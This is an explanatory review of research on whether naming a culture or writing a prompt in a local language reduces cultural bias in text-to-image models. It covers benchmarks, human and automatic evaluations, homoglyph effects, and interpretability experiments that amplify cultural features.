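# Do cultural prompts and non-English prompts reduce cultural bias in text-to-image generation?

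## What is cultural bias in image generation, and how is a prompt supposed to reduce it?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, called a prompt, into an image. These models learn from very large collections of captioned pictures from the web, in which the United States and Western Europe are heavily overrepresented. The result is cultural bias, which means that the model systematically defaults to one culture when the prompt names none, or shows other cultures inaccurately or as stereotypes.

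Users can name a culture in the prompt or write the prompt in that culture's language, and both remedies take almost no effort. Both assume that the model has learned what, for example, Italian homes look like, and produces American ones only because nothing in the prompt indicated otherwise. If that is right, a small cue should be enough. If the model has mostly learned stereotyped images of Italy, the same cue will produce those stereotypes.

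### From prompt to image

In a commercial text-to-image system, meaning the whole product that people use, a language model often rewrites the prompt before it reaches the image model. This step is known as prompt revision. According to Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, it can expand, translate or otherwise change the prompt, users typically cannot switch it off, and the web interfaces do not show them the revised prompt. When the researchers sent "a couple" to Google's Imagen 4, the revised prompt described a man and a woman on a beach at sunset, him in a linen shirt and her in a white sundress.

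Next, a text encoder converts the text, revised or not, into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text or an image, arranged so that similar items lie close together. The image model works only from these numbers. In the common diffusion design, it starts with random noise and removes it in small steps. At each step, the embeddings steer the picture toward the kind of image that had similar captions in training. Details the prompt leaves open, such as the sofa, the windows or the height of the ceiling, default to how they usually looked in the training pictures.

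Adding a geographic cue, as in "a living room in Italy", changes the embeddings and moves the picture toward images whose captions mentioned Italy. In a system with prompt revision, the cue can also change the prompt before it is embedded, because the rewriting model may add Italian-looking objects. Urman and colleagues found that "vespa", "gelato" and "terracotta" were among the most distinctive words in revised prompts for Italy.

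The same words in Italian, "un salotto in Italia", have a less predictable effect. An encoder trained on plenty of Italian text may place them close to the English version, perhaps a little nearer to pictures with Italian captions. One trained mainly on English may produce a poor embedding, and the picture may not show a living room at all. Translation can also introduce ambiguity. The other common Italian word for a living room, "soggiorno", also means a stay, so "un soggiorno in Italia" reads like a holiday. And the Italian may never reach the encoder. Urman and colleagues report that DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every revised prompt in English, so the original language could influence the picture only through its effect on the English rewrite.

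Many comparisons change both the place named in the prompt and the language it is written in. For example, the benchmark of Urman and colleagues compares "a living room" in English with "a living room in Italy" in Italian. This suits an audit of how systems treat different countries, but it can't show whether the place or the language caused a difference between the two images. Separating the two effects also requires testing "a living room in Italy" in English and "a living room" in Italian.

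| Prompt | Cultural signal | Type |
|---|---|---|
| "a living room" | none | neutral |
| "a living room in Italy" | country | mild |
| "un salotto" | language | mild |
| "un salotto in Italia" | country and language | mild |
| "a living room in a 1970s flat in Turin, with a marble-chip floor, roller shutters and a glass cabinet for the good plates" | place, period, setting and objects | detailed |

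A mild cultural prompt is one whose only cultural signal is a country, a nationality or the language it is written in. A detailed cultural prompt also describes the objects, clothing, setting or customs that the image should show. *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what a short prompt leaves out. The prompt "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding" doesn't mention the priest or the sacred fire, though both are essential to a faithful picture. A detailed prompt would include them, but whoever writes it has to know about them already, and the people who most need a better picture of a Hindu wedding may never have attended one.

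### Default, inaccuracy and stereotype

"Cultural bias" covers different faults, which may not all respond to the same remedy. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) offers a useful way to divide them, based on focus groups with 36 participants from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh, who suggested prompts and then examined images from four models. Those models are now old, and the researchers say the study is not a systematic evaluation, but the faults the participants described are still the right ones to look for.

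One form of cultural bias is a default to Western imagery. The prompt "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking Christian churches, and "Toddler in marketplace" produced white-skinned toddlers in what appeared to be Western grocery stores. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found that the problem persists in newer models, with a US-like default in all five open models it tested.

Bias can also take the form of inaccuracy, where the model depicts the culture but gets it wrong. The participants asked for Heer Ranjha, a love story about a couple from rural Punjab, and got a lone man dressed as a North Indian monarch. Images for Bangladesh's Language Day contained Hindi text, although the day honours Bengali.

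Stereotyping can occur even when every detail is realistic. One participant noticed that in images of a political protest in Pakistan, all the men wore shalwar kameez (a long tunic over loose trousers) and most wore prayer caps, although Western clothing is quite common among Pakistani men. Each figure is realistic, but together they are too alike. Urman and colleagues describe stereotyping as a special case of flattening. Flattening reduces a culture to a few features that appear whatever the subject of the prompt, and it becomes stereotyping when those features are also recognisable clichés. For example, putting the same grey radiator in every Italian interior would be flattening but not stereotyping, because few people associate grey radiators with Italy.

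Reducing the Western default can make stereotyping worse. An image of an American church doesn't stereotype Pakistan, but once the prompt names a place there, clichés may replace the Western imagery. For the prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar", a participant from Pakistan had hoped for the city's markets, old frescoes and woodwork, but got "a dusty street with a few rickshaws". A test that measures only whether the picture still looks Western would count this as a success. In *CAIRE*, Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues (2025) find the same pattern in the earlier literature, where vague prompts produce disproportionately Western images and requests for cultural inclusion produce stereotyped, offensive or factually wrong ones.

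Captions probably explain part of this. A person who photographs an ordinary sitting room in Bologna has little reason to write "Italy" in the caption, but a photo of a villa with vines and a terracotta floor gets labelled with the country's name. Adding "Italy" to a prompt therefore steers the image toward whatever photographers and travel sites thought worth labelling as Italian.

Naming the place does not reliably remove the default either. Qadri and colleagues report that white, Western people still appeared in images for prompts such as "People eating street food in Lahore".

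### Where cultural prompting comes from

The term "cultural prompting" comes from research on language models, which produce text. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues proposed it as a way for users to control the cultural values in a model's answers. They asked five versions of OpenAI's GPT ten questions from large international values surveys, such as whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Using an established method, they converted each model's ten answers into a point on a map with two axes, one from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. They used survey data to place 107 countries and territories on the same map. They measured a model's bias toward or against a country as the straight-line distance between their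 two points.

Without any cultural cue, all five versions gave answers close to those of the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. GPT-4o's answers were at a distance of 0.20 from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. The researchers then told each model that it was an average human being born in a given country and living there, and repeated the questions. They varied the wording in ten ways so that the results wouldn't depend on one phrasing. For GPT-4o, the average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57. Cultural prompting brought the answers closer to the survey data for 71% of countries with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4-turbo.

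The average hides large differences between countries. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The default answers were already close to what Finns say, and the instruction to answer as a Finn moved them further away. Distances also rose for Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland. The instruction may have produced caricatures in text, like the dusty street in images, but distances on a map cannot establish that.

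*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Tao and colleagues tested only proprietary models, with handwritten prompts. Results from a wider range of models are broadly similar. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Llama 3.1 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most favoured the United States when no culture was specified, and cultural prompting moved seven of the eight closer to the target culture. Japan and China remained difficult to match, even though the group included Chinese models.

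The method has worked fairly well for text, with exceptions that a user could not easily have predicted. It is unclear how much of that success carries over to images. A survey answer is a choice from a short list, and moving it one step in the right direction counts as progress. A picture of a living room includes a floor, a lamp, a window and many other details, each of which can be wrong separately. Tao and colleagues caution against generalising from survey answers even to other uses of the same language models.

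### Does the local language help in text?

Prompting in the local language looked like the weaker option when Tao and colleagues wrote. They cited evidence from 14 countries and languages that it did not align answers with national surveys. They also noted that prompting in Arabic, Spanish or English cannot single out one culture, because many countries share each language.

Later work was more encouraging. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that the same model can show different cultural values when asked the same question in a different language. The most encouraging result is from *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a test of 2,610 questions about everyday situations in 51 regions, in 14 languages. The best set-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, answered 44.48% of the questions correctly in the original languages and 36.40% in English translation.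 Lin and colleagues suggest that translation loses some of the cultural context carried by the native language.

That is plausible, but the test favours the effect. The question writers deliberately left out explicit hints about the culture, so vocabulary and idiom had to signal it, as "in Italy" does in a cultural prompt. The English versions were machine translations, and the comparison covers a single set-up, in which a question in the local language might also have led the web search to better local pages. The 8-point difference shows that language can act as a cue when few others are present, but not that it adds much once the prompt names the country.

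Studies that come closer to that question disagree. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared English and native-language prompts that stated the same country. The native language moved Claude toward more collectivist answers and Gemini in the opposite direction, while another model followed the stated country regardless of language. In *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025), a study of how language models express symptoms of depression, local-language prompts improved cultural alignment in 15 of 30 settings, and the overall change was not significant. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* found that English wording consistently led to more severe assessments of depression than Chinese wording, while the effect of cultural prompts seemed to depend on the model.

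*Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) describes conflicting findings on prompting in local languages and adds new evidence. One earlier study found that multilingual prompting made answers more varied and roughly halved the rate of fabrications. Others found that working in the local language did not reliably improve cultural accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Rathore asked Claude and Gemini for stories from three Indian traditions, the Rajasthani epic of Pabuji, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales, and compared the results with authentic texts. Prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali lowered the similarity to the tradition by between 0.11 and 0.27 on a scale whose maximum is 1. Rathore suggests that a local language may draw on a broader range of cultural material without helping the model reproduce one narrow, poorly documented tradition. Rathore also notes that the scores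 may partly reflect how similarity was measured, because the authentic texts were English translations and the embedding model that compared them had learned mainly from English and other well-resourced languages.

### How researchers measure cultural bias in images

Rathore's problem is a general one with embedding similarity, which takes the least effort of the common measures. It is usually calculated as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. CLIPScore applies this to an image and its prompt, using CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space. Urman and colleagues apply it to pairs of images and subtract the result from 1 to measure how far a cultural cue has moved the image's embedding. This is a good way to find out whether "in Italy" had an effect, but it doesn't show whether the new room resembles a home in Italy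 or the dining room of an Italian restaurant in Chicago. When *Exposing Blindspots* put images through five rounds of editing toward a target country, CLIPScore stayed flat or rose slightly while the scores from raters native to the country fell sharply.

In visual question answering (VQA), a model describes images or answers questions about them. The TIFA method derives its questions from the prompt, such as whether there is a bride or a groom, so it includes no question about the sacred fire if the prompt didn't mention one. Open-ended descriptions avoid this restriction but depend on what the describing model picks out, and that model has biases too. The CAIRE method of Yayavaram and colleagues first matches the image to encyclopedia entries and then has a model rate, from 1 to 5, how relevant the image is to each culture on a list. Its ratings of generated images correlated at 0.56 with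 those of human raters, where 1 would be perfect agreement. However, maximising relevance could reward stereotypes, since a living room with a gondola on the wall and a Vespa by the sofa would presumably be rated very relevant to Italy.

People from a culture can notice what an image of it leaves out or gets wrong. Nayak and colleagues collected three ratings for each of 3,637 images from people in ten countries, and compared them with the scores of several automatic methods. The best automatic score for how well an image matched its prompt, including what the prompt only implied, had a correlation of 0.31 with the human ratings, but the human raters' correlation with one another was only 0.38. People from the same country often disagree about whether a picture gets their culture right, so it takes many ratings to tell whether a small difference between two prompts is real.

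Even good raters can judge only the images they are shown. Nayak and colleagues showed one image per model for each prompt, and acknowledge that this makes stereotypes hard to identify. A single image of a Pakistani man in a prayer cap is unremarkable, and the stereotype becomes visible only when many images repeat it. Most studies also recruit raters by country, so someone from Milan may judge a living room in Palermo without knowing what homes there look like.

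## Does naming a culture make it more recognisable in the image?

The simplest test of a cultural prompt is to generate images with and without a country's name and ask people who live there whether the images look like their country.

*Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (Basu, Babu and Pruthi, 2023) tested this with DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, using ten common nouns: city, beach, house, festival, road, dress, flag, park, wedding and kitchen. Some prompts were neutral, such as "high definition image of a house", and others named a country, such as "high definition image of a typical house in Japan". Each of the 540 participants, from 27 countries, saw 80 pictures, half of them made with the name of their own country. They rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture reflected the houses, roads or weddings around them, without knowing which model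 had made it. The study used trick questions, such as a picture of mangoes presented as apples, to exclude people who weren't paying attention.

Naming the country in the prompt raised the average rating from 2.39 to 3.49. Ratings rose in all 27 countries, from 1.94 to 3.43 in Greece and from 1.95 to 3.55 in Japan, but only from 3.35 to 3.54 in the United States, where pictures made without the country's name already looked fairly familiar. Adding the country's name raised ratings by 1.44 points for DALL-E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion.

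With the country named, national averages ran from 3.10 in New Zealand to 3.83 in Mexico, so most of the gap between the United States and everyone else had closed. Basu and colleagues stress how much room for improvement remained, since 14 countries still scored between 3 and 3.5. That may be too pessimistic, because nobody rated real photographs. We don't know what score Athenians would give to a photograph of a street in Athens, and even Americans gave only 3.54 to the generated pictures of their own country.

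Other parts of the design probably exaggerate the effect of naming the country. The word "typical" appeared only in the prompts that named a country, so some of the gain could be due to that word. Participants also found the pictures from those prompts more realistic (4.14 against 3.73 for DALL-E 2), and said that realism had moderately influenced their ratings. And naming the country is almost certain to improve a picture of its flag.

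The study also mostly covers countries with plenty of pictures online. The researchers tried to recruit in 88 countries but got fewer than five responses each from Nigeria, Kenya, Pakistan and Bangladesh, which left South Africa as the only African country.

They also tested whether CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, could replace the participants. CLIP's scores matched people's ratings on which of two pictures was better only 52.4% of the time, barely above chance. This is a reason for caution about any study that uses a model as the judge.

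### Naming the culture in its own language

*Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that reads images can tell which culture a generated picture is supposed to show. The paper appeared at CVPR 2026, a leading computer vision conference, and is the most direct test so far of what naming a culture adds.

*Where Culture Fades* presents CultureBench, a benchmark of 7,932 photographs collected through web searches and checked by hand. It covers 15 regions defined by language: Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Turkish and nine languages of European origin. Each photograph has two captions in the region's language, one naming only the object and one adding a cultural style. In an example from the paper's supplement, the plain caption means "This is a stone rabbit figurine, smiling gently while holding a flower", while the styled caption calls it a "Japanese-style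 stone rabbit figurine".

Both captions are in Japanese, so even the plain one is a mild cultural prompt. The comparison therefore measures what naming a style adds when the prompt is already in the local language. Keeping the language constant makes sense because a prompt's language can override the culture named in the prompt.

Shi and colleagues generated pictures from the captions with AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion, two 2024 diffusion models designed to accept non-English prompts. They scored the pictures with a test they call CultureVQA. Two image-reading models, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash, receive each picture without its prompt and must choose one of the 15 regions or "unrecognisable". Random guessing among these 16 options would be right 6.25% of the time.

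Naming the style in the caption made the judges more likely to identify the intended culture. They identified it in 44.39% of AltDiffusion's pictures with styled captions, up from 23.05% with plain captions, and in 35.62% of PEA-Diffusion's, up from 21.65%.

The scores for plain captions are well above chance. The language may explain some of that, but the objects described must also contribute. One plain caption for China describes classical pavilions by the water with upturned eaves, which is almost enough to identify the culture.

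It is harder to say whether 44% is a good score. More than half of the pictures failed even when the prompt named the culture, but some real objects would fail too. The researchers report that CultureVQA's judges were 91.57% accurate on real photographs, close to the 94.18% of 30 human experts. However, that task was easier because it involved picking which of four photographs matched a given culture, so guessing would have scored 25%.

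Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Polytropos*, ran a harder test on real photographs. They had GPT-4.1-mini name the culture of 374 museum objects without a list of options, and its answers agreed with the museum's records for 52.14% of the objects. The objects and scoring differ from CultureBench, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that even a perfect image generator might not score 100%.

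### Two captions, two authors

People wrote the plain captions, and a language model, GPT5-Nano, wrote the styled ones. Ideally, each pair would differ only in the words that name the style, but the published examples often differ in other ways too.

The stone rabbit captions differ slightly, with the rabbit hugging the flower in the styled Japanese caption and holding it in its hands in the plain one. The Italian pair has a more serious difference. The styled caption asks for a bowl of spiral pasta "in stile italiano", while the plain one asks for a bowl of "noodles", a word Italians use mainly for the Asian kind. That change alone could move the picture from Italy to East Asia. In the Ukrainian pair, the styled caption names the bandura, a traditional Ukrainian instrument, while the plain one asks for a "traditional zither". A detailed cultural prompt can help by naming the right instrument,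 but a user who only adds "Ukrainian-style" wouldn't get that help.

The gains of 21 and 14 points therefore probably overstate the effect of a style word alone. A cleaner experiment would delete the style words from each styled caption and leave the rest unchanged. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because Basu and colleagues also found an improvement with prompts built from a fixed template.

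### The weak-activation explanation

According to Shi and colleagues, the models have learned what Japanese things look like, but a plain prompt activates that knowledge too weakly to affect the picture. To test this, they looked inside the text encoder.

The researchers first looked for the layer where culture matters most. A text encoder processes a prompt through a stack of layers, and in each layer, attention controls how much the representation of one word draws on the others. They measured the attention between the style words and the noun at every layer and subtracted the corresponding value for the plain caption. The difference peaked at layer 16 in PEA-Diffusion and layer 14 in AltDiffusion.

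This step is less conclusive than it looks. A plain caption contains no style words, so it is unclear what the subtracted value represents. The researchers also report no comparison with ordinary adjectives, so layer 16 could be where the encoder attaches any description to a noun, whether "wooden" or "Japanese".

Within the chosen layer, they searched for the units that respond to culture. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the layer's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 4,096 features. Shi and colleagues call them neurons, although they belong to the autoencoder and not to the text encoder itself. Each feature received a score:

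score = (share of styled examples in which it is active) × (its average strength when active)

They ranked the features, discarded those that also responded strongly to plain captions, and kept the few above a sharp drop in scores. Each culture had one or a few standout features, which differed between cultures.

Masking the selected features, which means switching them off, lowered PEA-Diffusion's score with styled captions from 35.62% to 7.65%, close to chance. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen features lowered it only to 33.04%.

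Finally, the researchers returned to the plain captions and amplified the selected features by multiplying each one's activity by 1 + λ. For the main results, they set λ to 6, which made the features seven times as strong. The image model needed no retraining. PEA-Diffusion's score rose from 21.65% to 33.91%, and AltDiffusion's from 23.05% to 30.06%.

| Caption and intervention | AltDiffusion | PEA-Diffusion |
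|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23.05% | 21.65% |
| Plain, random features amplified | 20.38% | 21.04% |
| Plain, cultural features amplified | 30.06% | 33.91% |
| Styled | 44.39% | 35.62% |
| Styled, random features masked | 42.45% | 33.04% |
| Styled, cultural features masked | 12.04% | 7.65% |
| Random guessing | 6.25% | 6.25% |

### Is the knowledge really there?

Masking shows that the selected features matter, but the drop is larger than expected. If the features carried only what the style words add, masking them should have returned PEA-Diffusion to about 21.65%, its score with plain captions. Instead, the score fell 14 points below that. The features may also carry cultural signals that plain captions contain, such as the language or the upturned eaves, or masking may damage the picture so badly that the judges can't recognise anything in it. Shi and colleagues give no quality scores for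 the masked pictures, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

They also report masking results only as an average over the 15 cultures. A stronger test would switch off the Japanese features and check that Italian pictures are still recognisably Italian. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on models that read images. Across 25 cultural groups and three model architectures, removing a culture's neurons hurt performance on that culture but had little effect on the others. This makes localised cultural knowledge more plausible, but those models answer questions about pictures rather than generate them.

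Amplification is better evidence of weak activation, because it brings out what the image model could already produce. In PEA-Diffusion, it recovered 12.26 of the 13.97 points that the styled captions had added, or almost 90%. In AltDiffusion, it recovered 7.01 of 21.34, about a third. On 100 captions from outside CultureBench, the gains were smaller, from 15 correct pictures to 22 for PEA-Diffusion and from 15 to 20 for AltDiffusion. Weak activation therefore seems to explain most of the problem for PEA-Diffusion on CultureBench, but only part of it in the other tests.

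Shi and colleagues also tested a version fine-tuned by training a small added module on CultureBench photographs. It scored higher, at 36.63% for PEA-Diffusion and 32.66% for AltDiffusion. But this is weaker evidence of what the original models had already learned, since the fine-tuning could have added new knowledge.

The most persuasive demonstration is qualitative. The researchers kept the same neutral English prompt and random starting noise, and switched on the model's features for different cultures in turn. The features for China, Japan, Italy, Germany and Ukraine each gave the picture a visibly different style. The prompt contained no hint of Ukraine, so whatever looked Ukrainian must have come from the model.

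Someone still has to decide which culture's features to amplify. In that respect, amplification is like typing "Ukrainian-style" into the prompt, but more laborious. It shows that the model can respond to a clear cue, but not how accurately it depicts Ukraine. Shi and colleagues describe weak activation as a hypothesis with converging support, and don't claim to have established what individual neurons cause.

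The study examined the internal workings of only two models, both now fairly old. It tested newer models, including FLUX.1-dev (14.83%) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 (25.13%), only with plain captions, so how much they would gain from a named style is unknown. Their low scores could also partly reflect poor handling of the prompt's language. The study did not include a commercial system that rewrites the prompt before generating the image.

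A cultural cue can also draw only on associations the model learned in training. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) analysed captions in three large datasets used to train image models. In one of them, Re-LAION2B-en, 84.8% of captions that mentioned a living room gave no location, compared with 16.8% for hotels. A model trained on such data has far more examples from which to learn what "in Italy" means for a hotel than for a living room.

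The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions that give a location across the three datasets, and African countries for only a few percent. CultureBench covers languages that are comparatively well represented online, but for a culture that rarely appears in the captions, the simpler explanation is still that the model lacks knowledge of it.

### Recognisable is not the same as accurate

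CultureVQA tests whether a judge can tell which culture a picture is meant to show. A stereotyped picture can score well, as it can on CAIRE's relevance ratings. Shi and colleagues had experts screen stereotypes out of CultureBench's photographs and captions, but the test scores the pictures that models generate, and these can be stereotyped even when the captions are not.

Their amplification results hint at the problem. As they increased λ, the pictures moved closer to the prototypical features of the target culture, and the score rose to a peak of 35.92% at λ = 7 before falling to 32.61% at λ = 8. Up to that peak, CultureVQA rewarded making the rabbit look more Japanese, but it can't show whether the rabbit still resembled one that someone in Japan might put in the garden.

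Jiang and colleagues found that the culture of a museum object can be more recognisable in a generated picture than in a photograph. They had five models describe each of their 374 objects, gave the descriptions to an image generator, and asked GPT-4.1-mini to name the culture of the result. Its answers matched the museum's records for between 54.55% and 59.09% of the objects, depending on which model wrote the description, and for 52.14% when it was shown photographs instead. The gain was statistically clear for only two of the five models. The generated pictures also lost most of what made each object distinctive. GPT-4.1-mini claimed to identify the specific object in 0.49% of them, compared with 2.67% of the photographs.

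The researchers repeated the exercise for 230 of the objects, using descriptions written by museums. The resulting pictures were no more recognisable than the photographs (52.17% against 53.04%). The museums' descriptions also referred to a particular object more often than the models' did. Jiang and colleagues argue that a describer who knows only an object's type fills in the missing details with what is typical of that type. An image generator prompted with "Japanese-style" presumably does much the same.

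Some of the typical details in generated images are exaggerated. *Culture in Action* (2025) identified several overdone features, including Brazilian flags and bikinis at celebrations in Brazil, and chandeliers and baguettes at meals in France. Any of these would help a judge pick the right country. Image-reading models may be particularly easy to sway. Irawan (2026), in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, found that their accuracy on cultural images dropped heavily when misleading cues appeared alongside the subject, because their attention shifted to those cues. A flag could presumably sway them toward the right country in the same way, regardless of what else the image shows.

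People can miss errors too if they don't know the culture well enough. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), some pictures meant to show Switzerland contained Bavarian lederhosen. The only Swiss German evaluator consistently gave those pictures lower marks for coherence.

Recognisable pictures can also mislead as a set. *Where Do Images Come From?* used Stable Diffusion v1.3 to generate 250 pictures for each combination of object and country, with prompts such as "photo of a house in Nigeria", and compared them with real web photographs. Precision, the share of generated pictures that lie close to real ones in an embedding space, was moderate to high. Recall, the share of real pictures that lie close to generated ones, was almost zero. The typical picture was therefore fairly realistic, but the set left out nearly all the variety of the real photographs. Part of the gap may come from the short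 prompts, since real captions often contain more detail.

Newer models are not obviously better in this respect. In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 160,000 pictures from four models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and found that diversity tended to fall in newer versions. Across the four models, 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85% of those for the United States had a paved one. A judge could therefore often tell the two countries apart from the road alone.

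## Does the language of the prompt change which culture appears?

*Multi-Language Prompting*, part of Black Forest Labs' documentation for its image model FLUX.2, recommends prompting "in native languages for culturally authentic results". The company's general prompting guide says this makes local markets, architecture and atmosphere more accurate, and suggests French for Parisian scenes and Japanese for anime.

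The guide's examples can't show that language affected which culture appeared, because each prompt also names the place and has no English version for comparison. The French prompt asks for a food market in the Normandy countryside, the Thai one for a market near Bangkok and the Korean one for a rooftop garden in Seoul. Thai is also a risky choice of example, because some models handle it poorly. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested six recent systems in *Whose Values Are Generated?* and left the open-weight models, which include FLUX.2 [dev], out of the Thai and Hindi comparisons for this reason.

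Still, the idea behind the advice predates FLUX.2 and has some support. Several studies have found that the language of a prompt, or even one of its letters, can affect which culture appears in an image. They also suggest that this is most common in models with the weakest understanding of the language.

### One letter from another alphabet

A Latin A and a Greek A look identical, but computers store them as different characters, so a text encoder can treat them differently. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) replaced letters in prompts with such lookalikes, known as homoglyphs, which a reader would hardly notice. For "A city in bright sunshine", DALL-E 2 produced cities in various architectural styles. With a Greek A as the first letter, it produced Greek-looking cities, two of which resembled Athens with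 Mount Lycabettus in view. With the more noticeable Scandinavian Å, it produced cities by the water, like Bergen. Replacing the "o" in "of" in the prompt "A photo of an actress" with a Korean, Indian or Arabic lookalike changed the women's faces, clothing and jewellery to match stereotypes of those cultures.

To measure the effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers generated images with and without the foreign letter from the same random noise. They then used CLIP to compare both versions with a prompt that names the culture, such as "A small Greek town":

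relative bias = (similarity with the letter − similarity without it) ÷ similarity without it

If the letter raised the similarity from a hypothetical 0.20 to 0.25, the relative bias would be 25%. The Greek letter mainly affected images of buildings, while the Korean and African letters strongly affected images of people. The Arabic letter affected images of people, buildings and a mixed group of subjects that included clothing, food and religion. The Cyrillic letter had a weaker but still noticeable effect.

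Struppek and colleagues traced the effect to the text encoder. CLIP's encoder, which both models used, placed the characters of each script in a separate area of its embedding space. When the researchers added the difference between the embeddings of a Latin and a Korean character to the embedding of an English prompt, the image took on Korean features. In a statistical test, characters from all five scripts they examined were significantly associated with the matching cultures. The same test showed no significant association for any of the scripts in a multilingual version of CLIP, trained on data in a hundred languages. This comparison covered only embeddings, not images.

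This is probably because the original CLIP was trained mostly on English text with occasional foreign characters. In such data, a Greek letter presumably appears mainly with pictures of Greece, so it works much like the adjective "Greek". An encoder trained on many Greek captions has also processed the letter with pictures of everyday subjects, such as sofas and cats, so it should associate the letter less strongly with Greek landmarks such as the Acropolis.

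### One translated word

Whole words are closer to what a user would type. Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Cultural Chasms*, built a dataset called CulText2I from six models, ten languages and 200 concepts, such as food, wedding, city and god. They varied how much of the prompt was in the other language, as in these examples for food and Russian:

| Change | Prompt |
|---|---|
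| None | "a photo of food" |
| Whole prompt translated | "фото еда" |
| Only the concept translated | "a photo of еда" |
| Nationality named in English | "a photo of Russian food" |
| Random Cyrillic letters added | "a photo of food йкуаскымдо" |

The fully translated example isn't good Russian (it reads roughly as "photo food"), which makes the partly translated prompts the more useful comparison.

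Ventura and colleagues used a version of CLIP to compare the resulting images with phrases such as "a photo with Spanish style", one for each culture. They counted a language as correct if its images were, on average, closest to the matching phrase. Stable Diffusion 2.1 got all ten languages right when an English prompt named the nationality. It also got all ten right when only the concept was translated, so one word of Russian was enough to shift the images toward Russia.

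AltDiffusion did worse, getting eight languages right with one kind of prompt and five with the other. The paper gives the higher score to the translated concept, but it also argues that naming the nationality compensates for AltDiffusion's encoder, which makes sense only if the scores are reversed. Whenever AltDiffusion got a language wrong with a translated concept, its images were closest to American or German style.

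Ventura and colleagues suggest that AltDiffusion's images carry less culture than Stable Diffusion's because of how its multilingual encoder was trained. That encoder learned to place words with the same meaning close together whatever their language, whereas Stable Diffusion's was merely exposed to other languages in its training data. If "еда" and "food" have nearly the same embedding, the image model can't distinguish the Russian word from the English one. The result fits the letter experiment, in which multilingual training also removed the association between script and culture.

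In a separate test, a model that reads images had to name the country of origin without a list of options. Averaged over the six models, its accuracy was highest for Russian (0.73) and Hindi (0.69) and below 0.3 for English and Spanish. Human annotators chose between Russia, China, Spain, Germany and the United States for a sample of images, and their majority vote matched the intended culture 74.4% of the time. Both results combine several kinds of prompt, including ones that named the nationality, so they don't show how much the language contributed.

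Adding a single Arabic, Russian or German letter to "a photo of king" also gave the king features of the corresponding culture. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for the most effective strings of letters. For Chinese, Hindi and Arabic, among others, these strings were as accurate as naming the nationality. This result is close to circular, because one version of the algorithm targeted the same "a photo with Spanish style" phrases that the scoring used. However, the more non-English text a prompt contained, the less reliably the image showed the requested concept.

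### When the language and the named culture disagree

In most of these prompts, the foreign word or letter was the only cultural cue. *SoS*, short for "Surface over Semantics" (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026), tested prompts whose language and script (the surface) pointed to one culture and whose meaning (the semantics) pointed to another. For example, when "a German person" was written in Finnish, the study measured whether the image followed the German meaning or the Finnish surface.

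The prompts covered 171 cultural identities, each combined with "person", "woman" and "man" in three slightly different phrasings. Native speakers translated the prompts from English into 13 other languages, including Finnish, Hindi, Amharic, Chinese and Arabic. Holtermann and colleagues then generated one image per prompt with each of seven models, about 150,000 images in total. AltDiffusion and two versions of the Russian model Kandinsky officially support languages other than English. Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev do not advertise such support.

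The score for each image depends on two average embeddings, both of which include images from all seven models. The first covers all images meant to show the named culture, whatever the language of the prompt. The second covers all images made from prompts in the same language, whatever culture they named.

SoS score = similarity to the named culture's average image − similarity to the prompt language's average image

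As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model receives the prompt "a German person" in Finnish. If its image has a similarity of 0.60 to the average German image and 0.68 to the average image from Finnish prompts, the score is 0.60 − 0.68 = −0.08, so the prompt's language had more influence than its meaning. If another model's image has similarities of 0.70 and 0.65, the score is +0.05, so the meaning had more influence.

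The calculation uses no text, which is an advantage over CLIPScore because CLIP understands many of these languages poorly. But the average image from Finnish prompts represents whatever the seven models tend to produce when prompted in Finnish, whether or not it depicts Finland. If they reliably produced something unrelated to Finland, an image of it would still count as following the language.

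AltDiffusion had the only positive mean score, at 0.05. Kandinsky-3 was close to zero at −0.007, while Kandinsky 2.1 scored −0.043 and SDXL −0.048. The differences between models are more informative than the signs, because the two averages pool different mixtures of images and an evenly balanced image might not score exactly zero.

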